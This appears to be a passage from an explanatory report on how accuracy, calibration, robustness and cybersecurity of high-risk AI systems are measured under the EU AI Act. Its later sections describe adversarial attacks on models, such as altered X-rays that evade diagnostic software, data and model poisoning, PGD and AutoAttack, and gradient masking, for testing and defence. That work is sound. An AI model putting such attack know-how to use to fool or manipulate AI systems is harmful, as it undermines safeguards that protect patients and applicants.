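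Another part covers tests of whether one model is better than another. Its introduction mentions a new model with 97.8% accuracy where the previous best had 96.2%. On 500 shared test cases, that would be 489 correct answers against 481. The McNemar test, which the specification includes, uses only the cases where exactly one model is right. If the new model corrects eight old errors and makes no new ones, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it corrects 19 and makes 11 new ones, the split would occur by chance about 20% of the time, which is weak evidence that the new model is better.

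A full standard is due to replace the 2022 specification and will also cover regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 4213* (2026) dates the draft to July 2026, and ISO/IEC lists it in the enquiry phase. The new standard will make scores easier to compare, but an international standard doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act, and the European standard for accuracy is still unfinished. The 2022 specification has no section on calibration or on monitoring after release, which both matter for reliability.

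### Checking confidence scores

A doctor can rely on a model more safely if its confidence scores indicate when it is likely to be wrong. To check this calibration, a tester groups the cases by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The table makes this comparison for the model with 940 correct answers.

| Average confidence | Cases | Correct answers | Share correct | Gap |
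|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 600 | 594 | 99% | 2 points |
| 90% | 300 | 276 | 92% | 2 points |
| 85% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 15 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of cases and nₘ is the number in group m. The result is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.033, or 3.3%. This looks small even though the model is badly overconfident in the 100 cases where a doctor most needs a warning.

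The ECE also depends on how the tester groups the cases. If all the cases go into one group, the average confidence is 93.7% and the accuracy is 94%, so the ECE falls to 0.3%. A provider that declares an ECE should therefore publish the groups too. A well-calibrated model may still not be useful. If 4% of people have a disease, a screening model that gives everyone a 4% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish those who have the disease from those who don't.

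### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers that includes the correct one with a chosen probability. It works with any model, including a badly calibrated one. To get at least 90% coverage, a provider can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 500 labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. High scores indicate surprises.
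3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (500 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 451st smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new case, keep every answer whose score is at most 0.85, meaning every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a patient a 97% chance of being healthy, the set contains only "healthy". If it gives 70%, the set contains both "healthy" and "ill", and the hospital can refer the patient to a doctor.

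The guarantee assumes that the 500 cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the lowest 451 is at least 451/501, just over 90%. Random draws from one stable population meet this condition. A new scanner or a different group of patients can violate it, so robustness tests have to examine the effect of such changes.

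Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all people. If 4% of people are ill, a system could include the correct answer in every healthy person's set, omit it from every ill person's set, and still have 96% coverage. Providers can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class, if they have data from enough ill people. They should also report the size of the sets, because a system that always answers "healthy or ill" has perfect coverage but gives no information.

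This suits Article 9(8), which calls for probabilistic thresholds, better than a confidence score alone. A provider could promise 95% coverage for ill and healthy people separately, and a single answer for at least 80% of patients. An authority could test both claims on new cases.

### When equally good models disagree

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose another check on individual decisions. A provider trains many models of similar accuracy and calculates a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models that disagree with the majority. If 160 out of 200 models would accept an applicant and 40 would reject her, the ratio is 0.2. At the maximum of 0.5, the models are evenly split, so the decision depends entirely on which one the provider chose.

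The check takes fairly little computation. On the artificial data, training 200 models on resampled data revealed most of the conflicts, whereas training 10,000 models on identical data missed many. A test with 253 decision trees that predicted whether Americans had a job gave similar results. However, models counted as similarly accurate if they were within ten percentage points of the best model, which scored 77.6%. Some of the conflict may therefore come from models that nobody would choose. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are correct, since they may all have learned the same wrong labels.

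The researchers argue that the Act requires performance information about specific individuals. That reading is doubtful because the full phrase in Annex IV is "specific persons or groups of persons", and Article 13 includes the qualifier "when appropriate". Performance figures for groups would probably satisfy both provisions. Conflict ratios are still a good way to decide which applications a recruiter should read in full.

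### Monitoring after release

Performance has to stay consistent, so providers have to keep measuring it after the product goes on sale. AESIA recommends that providers keep a history of the accuracy metrics, show them to deployers on a dashboard and alert a person when the system no longer reaches the guaranteed minimum.

Inputs are available immediately, so monitoring usually starts with them. Banks often compare old and new data with the population stability index:

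PSI = Σ (newᵢ − oldᵢ) × ln(newᵢ / oldᵢ)

Here oldᵢ and newᵢ are the shares of cases in category i. If the share of patients over 70 rises from 20% to 35%, the index is 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) − 0.15 × ln(0.65/0.80) = 0.115. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are minor and values above 0.25 are serious, so this shift is worth a closer look. Significance tests are an alternative, but with 100,000 cases in each period, even a rise from 20% to 20.5% would be statistically significant. A provider that tests 20 stable inputs every month at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm a month.

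Drift in the inputs doesn't always reduce accuracy, and accuracy can fall without it. In a recession, for example, borrowers with the same income and savings as before may default more often. Detecting this requires new labels, which often arrive late. A bank may wait two years to learn whether a customer repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A hospital soon finds out which of the patients a model flags are ill, but those the model missed may return months later or go elsewhere. The hospital can therefore calculate precision long before sensitivity.

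One remedy is to examine a random sample of the people the model cleared. Of the 868 people Model B cleared, 4 were missed cases, so a sample of 500 would contain about two, which is enough to detect a collapse in performance but not a moderate decline. Overall accuracy is easier to track, but with 200 newly labelled cases a month the margin of error is about three points, so a fall from 94% to 91% could go unnoticed for several months. The post-market monitoring plan required by Annex IV should therefore state how large a decline the provider could detect and how long that would take.

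## How can robustness to faults and changed conditions be assessed?

When a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, its diagnostic software can become less accurate even if the software stays the same. The new images may be brighter or sharper than the ones the model learned from, so accuracy measured on the old machine is a poor guide to accuracy on the new one. Robustness tests create or collect examples of such changes in advance and measure how much performance drops. Software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays can illustrate most of these tests.

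### What Article 15(4) requires

High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and the provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The Act doesn't define these three terms. Engineers usually use "fault" for a defect and "error" for the wrong value it produces. For example, a dead row of pixels in the X-ray detector is a fault, and the black stripe it leaves in the image is an error. An inconsistency could be a patient's age differing between the image file and the hospital's records.

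A new X-ray machine that works perfectly doesn't fit any of these terms well. But Recital 75 also mentions unexpected situations, and Nolte and colleagues, in their legal analysis, read Article 15(4) as covering changes in the data. A provider would gain little by arguing that Article 15(4) excludes such changes, because Article 15(1) requires consistent performance anyway.

Providers have to test more than the model because the article lets them rely on redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act requires an assessment of each component, then an overall result that combines these assessments. This could miss failures that arise between components. For example, an update to the image viewer might rotate pictures before they reach the model. The viewer and the model would each pass their own tests, and only a test of the complete system would reveal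 the problem.

It is also unclear how robust a system has to be. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level, which sounds more lenient than "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues interpret "appropriate" to mean "as resilient as possible", but they still take account of the intended purpose, the state of the art and the balance with other requirements. On this reading, a provider that meets its own threshold could still be in breach if it ignored an easy improvement. Article 15(5) requires systems only to be "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues consider this a slightly lower standard and attribute the difference to the provider's limited control over attackers.

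They also find no definition of "consistent" performance. Researchers often measure consistency as the variance of accuracy over time, but by that measure a model that is wrong half the time every month counts as perfectly consistent. A provider should therefore set a minimum accuracy for each month as well as a limit on the variation.

### Accidents and attacks

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. Nolte and colleagues match non-adversarial robustness, which concerns noise and shifts in the data, to Article 15(4). They match adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberately manipulated inputs, to the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5).

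EU law isn't entirely consistent about this division. Recital 27 includes resistance to manipulation under "technical robustness", which Nolte and colleagues believe is left over from the 2019 ethics guidelines. The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate causes of harm. A certificate under that law can create a presumption that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but it is unclear whether the certificate also counts as evidence about accidental faults.

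The division affects how a tester searches for failures. Suppose a black stripe on an X-ray changes the diagnosis in only one of 2,000 possible positions. A test of 100 random positions would miss it 95% of the time. That may be acceptable for accidents, because a stripe would rarely land there by chance, but an attacker would look for that position. Good results on random disturbances are therefore weak evidence that a system meets Article 15(5).

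### Corruption tests

In a corruption test, the tester damages images with known diagnoses in a controlled way and measures accuracy before and after. The tester first chooses a disturbance, such as sensor noise, and defines several levels of severity, ideally from measurements on real machines. A common way to summarise the results is:

relative degradation = (A₀ − Ā) / A₀

Here A₀ is the accuracy on undamaged images and Ā is the average accuracy across the severity levels. The table compares two invented models.

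| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged images | 94% | 88% |
| Noise level 1 | 93% | 88% |
| Noise level 2 | 92% | 87% |
| Noise level 3 | 89% | 86% |
| Noise level 4 | 82% | 84% |
| Noise level 5 | 69% | 80% |
| Average of levels 1 to 5 | 85% | 85% |
| Relative degradation | 9.6% | 3.4% |

Model B looks almost three times as robust mainly because it starts from a lower accuracy. A model that guessed at random would have no degradation. The average also gives every noise level the same weight, although severe noise may be rare. If 80% of a hospital's images are undamaged and 10%, 5%, 3%, 1.5% and 0.5% have noise at levels 1 to 5, model A will be right about 93% of the time and model B about 88%. Model B would be the better choice for a mobile clinic whose old equipment usually produces noise at level 4 or 5.

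Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found a similar pattern in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which introduced a widely used test with 15 types of image corruption at five levels of severity. Newer image classifiers made far fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures than older ones, mainly because they were more accurate in general. Corruption added about as many mistakes for the newer classifiers as for the older ones.

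Nolte and colleagues warn that the result also depends on the accuracy metric. If 5% of the X-rays show tuberculosis, software that stops flagging anyone when the images are very noisy is still 95% accurate, so the provider should measure the drop in sensitivity too.

The measured drop in accuracy is an estimate. If noise turns 60 correct answers out of 1,000 into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.6. A provider that allows a drop of at most 5 points hasn't shown that the software stays within the limit, because the true drop could be larger than the measured one.

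### New hospitals and later years

A corruption test usually changes one thing at a time, whereas a move to another hospital can change the machines, the patients and the staff's habits at once. To test for this, the provider trains the model on data from all the hospitals but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats the process for each hospital. For changes over time, it can train the model on images up to a certain date and test it on later ones. If it splits the images at random instead, every hospital and year will appear in both the training and test data, and the results will be a poor guide to how the model would perform at a new hospital.

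The number of hospitals limits what such a test can establish, however many images each one supplies. Suppose the software's accuracy at five hospitals is 95%, 94%, 93%, 92% and 86%. The average is 92%, but if accuracy is roughly normally distributed across hospitals, a 95% prediction interval for a sixth hospital runs from about 81% to the maximum of 100%. The provider should report the result for each hospital, because a buyer whose patients resemble those at the worst one needs to know that accuracy there was only 86%.

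*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test of a commercial product that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, the AUC was 0.63. At the alert level used in the study, the product missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. The developer had used a different definition of sepsis, so the new location may not explain the whole gap.

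*Current Pathology Foundation Models are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) looked for the cause of such failures inside ten models that turn microscope images of tissue into numerical features for diagnosis. Its index compares the similarity between images of the same tissue type from different hospitals with the similarity between images of different tissue types from the same hospital. A value above 1 means that biology influences the features more than the hospital does. Only one model exceeded 1, and only slightly. Low values are a warning sign, but they don't measure harm, because a diagnostic system built on these features may learn to ignore the hospital.

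### Known changes with known effects

Hospitals often lack confirmed diagnoses for new images. Metamorphic tests work without them, because the tester only has to know how a change to the input should affect the output. For example, the software should reach the same result if the tester saves an X-ray in another lossless format or adds a narrow black border. The earlier example of tilted CVs is also a metamorphic test. Other metamorphic tests check only the direction of any change in the output. For instance, adding a relevant qualification to a CV should never lower its score.

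The usual metric for a metamorphic test is the share of cases in which the output breaks the rule. A provider can run the test on thousands of unlabelled images every night, which makes it useful for checking software updates. But software that never flags anyone would pass every test that expects an unchanged result, so metamorphic tests can't replace accuracy tests.

The rule itself can also be wrong. For example, mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the other side of the chest, as in a rare medical condition. Software that responds to this change may be working correctly, even if it violates a tester's rule that mirror images should get the same result. A radiologist should therefore review the rules before the provider treats violations as failures.

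### Fault injection and redundancy

Fault injection tests the whole system, including its backups. The tester deliberately causes a fault while the system is running and records whether the system detects the fault, how it responds and how long it takes.

| Fault | How to inject it | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels in the detector | Replace rows of the image with black | Send the image to a radiologist |
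| Frozen image | Send the previous patient's image again | Reject the duplicate |
| Lost connection to patient records | Cut the connection during an analysis | Stop, or show that data is missing |
| Memory error | Flip one bit in a stored model weight | Detect the change and reload the model |

A fault that flips a single bit in a stored weight can be serious. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit number, and flipping one bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping another might change it by less than a millionth, so the tester needs to try many bit positions.

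Suppose the tester injects 400 faults. Of these, 300 are harmless because they would not change the diagnosis even if undetected. The system detects 80 of the other 100 and gives a wrong diagnosis without warning for the remaining 20. The provider could truthfully report that the system handled 95% of all the faults or detected 80% of the dangerous ones. The second figure is more useful because the first improves whenever the tester adds harmless faults.

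Redundancy is less effective when the backup can fail for the same reason as the main component. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If one in ten of each sensor's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, both fail together about 0.11% of the time (0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)²), about eleven times as often. Two models trained on the same X-rays may also misread the same unusual image. A provider that relies on redundancy under Article 15(4) should therefore also inject faults that could affect both components.

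### What ISO/IEC 24029-1 provides

The best-known international document on these methods is a 31-page technical report about neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which nobody could test. Its six-step procedure is more practical:

1. State the robustness goals and choose metrics.
2. Plan the tests and write a protocol.
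3. Run the tests.
4. Analyse the results with the chosen metrics.
5. Interpret them.
6. Decide whether the system meets the goals, and return to an earlier step if it doesn't.

The report describes statistical, empirical and formal methods. Statistical methods compare performance on reference data with performance on changed data. Empirical methods, such as field trials, can involve expert judgement. Formal methods prove a property mathematically. An annex from ISO/IEC lists disturbances to images and sound, including blur, brightening, vibration and atmospheric turbulence.

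Under the statistical approach, a system counts as robust if the drop in its performance is "sufficiently low". ISO/IEC lets the user choose the threshold, the disturbances and the test data, and notes that deciding whether a dataset is relevant often depends on human judgement. CEN and CENELEC have adopted the ISO/IEC report in Europe, but the European Commission hasn't cited it for the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.

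A draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), would go further by setting mandatory steps for statistical tests. Providers would have to identify risks to robustness, define thresholds and justify them in writing. They would test each disturbance separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. They would also have to test the model regularly on data from actual use. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, statistical tests after a move to hardware that calculates with different precision. Voting on the draft closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

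The draft distinguishes rare conditions within a system's intended domain from inputs outside it. If a speech recognition system is designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is within its domain but Austrian German is not. A poor result on Austrian German doesn't necessarily mean the system is defective, but an Austrian employer would want to know about it before buying.

### One standard or many?

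A general standard can specify how to choose disturbances, but it can't list every relevant one for systems that process X-rays, CVs or speech. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) concludes that general standards alone won't be enough. According to the paper, a robustness claim has to specify both which aspect of performance should remain stable and under which disturbances. Both depend on the use, the data and the model, so a test that suits one system may be irrelevant for another.

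Tamponi and colleagues' main example compares two medical studies that used similar neural networks. One tested kidney cancer software against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other trained a tuberculosis model on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. They take this as evidence that similar systems can need very different tests. But the kidney cancer study also used training and test images from different sources, and an attacker could manipulate chest X-rays too, so the example may show only that two research teams chose different tests. The American X-rays also had labels for features associated with tuberculosis rather than confirmed cases, so a lower score could partly reflect a different diagnostic question.

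Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of guidance. A general standard would define shared terms and principles. Standards for each domain would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of tests, metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, to which providers could propose additions. For chest X-rays, for example, the domain standard might require a test with images from different machines, and the repository would list suitable datasets.

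There is a good case for relying mainly on one general standard. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has called for a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. A general standard is easier to maintain and quicker to write, which matters because the standards are already late. It also lets a company that sells both medical and recruitment software use one procedure for both. The Joint Research Centre wants the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for providers to choose suitable tests. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for requirements to be both that general and that prescriptive, and they point out that the Commission, in its own request, expects standards to offer at least a range of technical options.

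The two positions are closer than they appear, because one standard could set the procedure, including how to calculate a drop in accuracy and its uncertainty, while separate documents list disturbances for each domain. The repository is the weaker part of the proposal. A provider could recommend a test that its own product passes, so an independent party would have to review the entries. A provider that followed a newer method from the repository would also have useful evidence but no presumption of conformity.

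### What auditors lack

Even with a good standard, an auditor has to judge whether a provider's tests support its claim. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what such an audit needs. They screened 2,890 publications, selected 74 and derived 43 requirements, such as defining the scope of the claim and checking the quality of the test data. In July and August 2026 they invited 1,720 practitioners and researchers, found through GitHub and LinkedIn, to rate each requirement, and received 128 usable responses.

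About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, but this is weak evidence because few people would object to better data or clearer reports. The respondents were also fairly inexperienced. Some 57% were between 18 and 24, 40% had less than a year's experience assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third said they had taken part in such work. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real audit.

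The written comments are more informative. Respondents wanted auditors to know which parts of a system they may inspect, and asked for clearer thresholds and for practical guidance that doesn't depend on a particular tool. Some also warned about components from other companies, which led the researchers to add a 44th requirement. If the X-ray software uses an outside cloud service to prepare images, for example, an update to that service could suddenly change the diagnoses. The auditor should identify such dependencies, assess what would happen if they failed or changed, and state how limited access weakens the conclusion.

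### Disturbances nobody listed

A test suite covers only the disturbances its designers anticipated. Software that passes every test for noise, blur and dead pixels may still fail when a hospital starts using a new type of marker on its X-rays. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that evidence about one kind of change doesn't establish robustness to others, and ISO/IEC considers it unlikely that tests can cover enough inputs to guarantee performance.

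Testing more combinations soon becomes impractical. With ten disturbances at five levels, there are 50 individual tests, 1,125 combinations of two disturbances and 15,000 combinations of three. The provider has to select combinations that are likely or dangerous, such as a low radiation dose combined with patient movement.

Providers can find some of the disturbances missing from their tests by studying incident reports and running field trials. They can also add a detector that sends unfamiliar images to a radiologist, although it may miss a new kind of problem. Article 13 already requires the instructions for use to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect robustness. If the provider also listed the machines and disturbances it had tested, a hospital could check whether its new X-ray machine was among them before relying on the declared accuracy.

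## How can resistance to manipulated inputs be assessed?

Some countries require visa applicants to submit a chest X-ray to show they don't have tuberculosis. If the authority checks these images with diagnostic software, an applicant with the disease could alter the file so that the software reports healthy lungs, and a radiologist might not notice the change. A security test therefore has to search for changes that make the software give a wrong result, instead of adding random noise.

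### The five threats in Article 15(5)

According to the text published by the European Commission, high-risk systems must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to misuse a system, change its results or make it perform worse. This presumably covers the visa applicant, who is allowed to submit an X-ray but not to manipulate the result. The same paragraph lists five threats specific to AI.

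| Threat | Example for the X-ray software |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds wrongly labelled X-rays to the training data |
| Model poisoning | Someone tampers with a ready-made model that the provider builds on |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | An applicant alters her X-ray |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone uses the software's answers to learn about patients in the training data |
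| Model flaws | The model ignores part of each image, and someone exploits this |

The Act doesn't define model flaws, so the last example is only one possible reading. Poisoning and confidentiality attacks need their own tests, because poisoning targets the training data and confidentiality attacks target the model's secrets, rather than a single input. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for all these attacks.

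*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out guiding principles for the proposed Act's cybersecurity requirement. The requirement applies to the whole AI system, not only the model. The provider should start with a security risk assessment, then combine established cybersecurity practice with AI-specific controls throughout the system's life.

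So a system with a vulnerable model can still comply if other measures reduce the risk enough. For example, the visa authority could accept only digitally signed files sent directly by approved clinics, so that applicants never handle them. But the report also warned that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply at all.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

The planned European standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, which has been published as a draft (CEN/CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Its public enquiry began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date (CEN catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The German comment period ended on 15 July (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

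The draft takes the provider through five stages, which could look like this for the visa software:

1. Determine the relevant circumstances. Applicants upload their own files.
2. Identify vulnerabilities. The model reacts to changes that people can't see.
3. Identify threats. An applicant with tuberculosis may alter her X-ray.
4. Determine which risks are relevant. An infected person could pass the screening and go untreated.
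5. Select and implement measures. The authority accepts files only from clinics.

The section on measures follows the Act closely, with separate headings under each of the five threats for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks. CEN/CENELEC define a control as a measure that limits or manages the consequences of an attack over time. Generative AI has its own section.

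A further clause covers testing. Its headings include the events in a system's life that trigger a test, resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red teaming. The adversarial testing part covers which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. The last heading is "Acceptance criteria", which matters most to a provider who needs a pass mark. The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The free preview shows only the headings of the testing clause, and DIN sells the full draft from €149.80.

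One of the draft's four guiding principles lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible because some of the best methods don't work on large models. But "reasonably attainable" is nearly as vague as "appropriate", and most providers will interpret it for themselves. A small company might skip an expensive test that a larger competitor has to run on a very similar product.

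### Describing the attacker

A claim that a model resists adversarial examples means little without a description of the attacker. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate which changes would affect the output most. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit images and see the scores or decisions. A visa applicant would normally have only black-box access. The provider should still run white-box tests, because somebody could leak the model and because an attack developed on a similar model often works on the original.

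The tester also sets a budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Brightness values in an image usually run from 0 to 255. A budget of ℓ∞ = 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In a small picture with 3,072 values, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half the range or all of them by about 2.3 steps.

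Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

RA(ε) = (1/n) × Σ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

In this formula, xᵢ is one of n images, yᵢ is its correct diagnosis, f is the model, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the budget. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a single successful change reduces the image's contribution to 0.

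Nobody can try every possible change, so testers run an attack and count the images the model still gets right. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with popularising this measure, using the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. PGD repeatedly adjusts the image in a direction that increases the model's error, while keeping the total change within the allowed limit.

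Suppose the software classifies 940 out of 1,000 X-rays correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 376 of those 940. Robust accuracy is 56.4%, because 564 of the 1,000 X-rays are still classified correctly. Testers also report the attack success rate, which is 40% as a share of the 940 X-rays but 37.6% as a share of all 1,000. The test report should state which denominator it uses.

The choice of budget can decide which model looks better, as in this invented example.

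| Budget (steps out of 255) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 94% | 87% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% |
| 4 | 58% | 70% |
| 8 | 21% | 49% |

The provider of model A could choose a budget of 2 and truthfully claim to have the more robust product. Publishing the whole curve would be better. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) cautions that the area under such a curve isn't a fair way to compare models, because it also depends on their accuracy without an attack.

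These budgets are also convenient for researchers but not realistic for every use. A loan applicant can change the job title on her form but not her record at a credit agency. For a system that assesses loan applications, the tester should list the entries an applicant can falsify and how far she could change each without being caught.

### Why weak tests flatter a model

An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and less thorough testing gives a higher score.

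Some defences defeat the test without making the model much safer, a problem researchers call gradient masking. For example, the software might round each brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before analysing an X-ray. A tiny change then usually has no effect on the output, so PGD can't find a direction that increases the model's error. Larger changes within the budget may still fool the model.

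Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make such mistakes less likely. It combines several attacks with fixed settings. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, many models that had seemed reliable performed significantly worse under it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks. Two are versions of PGD, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so hiding the gradients doesn't stop it.

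Combining attacks matters because different attacks succeed on different images. Suppose one attack makes the X-ray software misclassify 300 of the 940 images it had classified correctly, another does so for 280, and 190 images are in both groups. Together the attacks succeed on 390 images, so robust accuracy is 55%. Testing with only one attack would have given 64% or 66%.

Developers who test against a fixed set of attacks can end up with defences that resist only those attacks. An adaptive test avoids this because the tester studies the defence and designs an attack against it. If the software has a detector that rejects suspicious X-rays, for example, the tester looks for images that fool both the model and the detector. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, also accepts adaptive tests by outsiders, but notes that they take a lot of time and by definition can't be standardised.

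The Commission wants the European standard's tests to be reproducible, but the most informative security test depends on the tester's skill. A reasonable compromise would be to require a fixed set of attacks for comparison, followed by an adaptive test by someone who didn't build the system, with a record of the time spent and methods tried. Two laboratories might still reach different results, in which case the lower robust accuracy would be the better estimate.

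An auditor can also spot some bad tests without repeating them. Robust accuracy should never rise when the attacker is allowed larger changes, and it should fall to almost zero when the attacker can change anything. If running the attack longer keeps finding new failures, the tester stopped too early. A black-box attack that does better than a white-box one suggests gradient masking.

### What the best models achieve

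*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary image classifiers. The table shows the most robust model in each category as of July 2026. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, while ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, without an attack |
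|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at barely above 70% for ℓ∞ attacks. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the figures may understate what is possible now. They still suggest that a provider who promised 95% robust accuracy on images would need exceptionally good evidence.

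Developers made most of these models robust through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. This usually lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and budget. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same design.

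Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a provider is choosing between the two kinds of model in the first row, and an attack always fools the ordinary one. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers manipulate more than about 7% of the images. If a successful attack does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point falls to about 0.4%. A provider can make this calculation under Article 9, although it will usually have to guess how often attacks occur.

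### Proving that no attack exists

Formal verification can prove that no change to the input within the budget alters the model's answer. Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, the tester describes the neural network and the required property mathematically, then uses software to check whether the property holds. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

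A very small network shows why some answers are inconclusive. It takes one number x and calculates max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). The tester wants to prove that the output is positive whenever x is between 2 and 4. The output is always 1 in this range. However, the first term is between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 3, so software that treats them separately can establish only that the output is between 2 − 3 = −1 and 4 − 1 = 3, which doesn't prove that it is positive. If the software divides the range of x into four equal parts and repeats the calculation for each, it gets bounds of 0.5 and 1.5 every time, which proves that the output is positive.

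Dividing the range works well for one input value, but halving each range once for an image with 3,072 values would create 2³⁰⁷² parts. Practical tools use tighter calculations and divide the problem more efficiently, though difficult cases can still take too long.

ISO/IEC also distinguish local from global properties. A local property concerns one test input, for instance that the network still recognises a particular car when the picture is rotated by up to 5 degrees. A proof of this doesn't extend to other pictures. A global property covers every possible input. Global properties are hard to define for images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own, but easier to define for a system that warns of aircraft collisions, whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed.

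An annual competition gives an idea of what verification tools can attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. In 20 of the sets, no network had more than 7.4 million parameters. The largest network was an image classifier, with problems ranging from a change to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. Researchers wanted to test the tools on this network, but its inclusion does not show that the tools succeeded.

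Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder for these methods to handle. One set of problems used two small vision transformers, with at most 76,000 parameters each, that classified only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The budget for altering the images was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Large language models have billions of parameters, so these methods are far from covering them.

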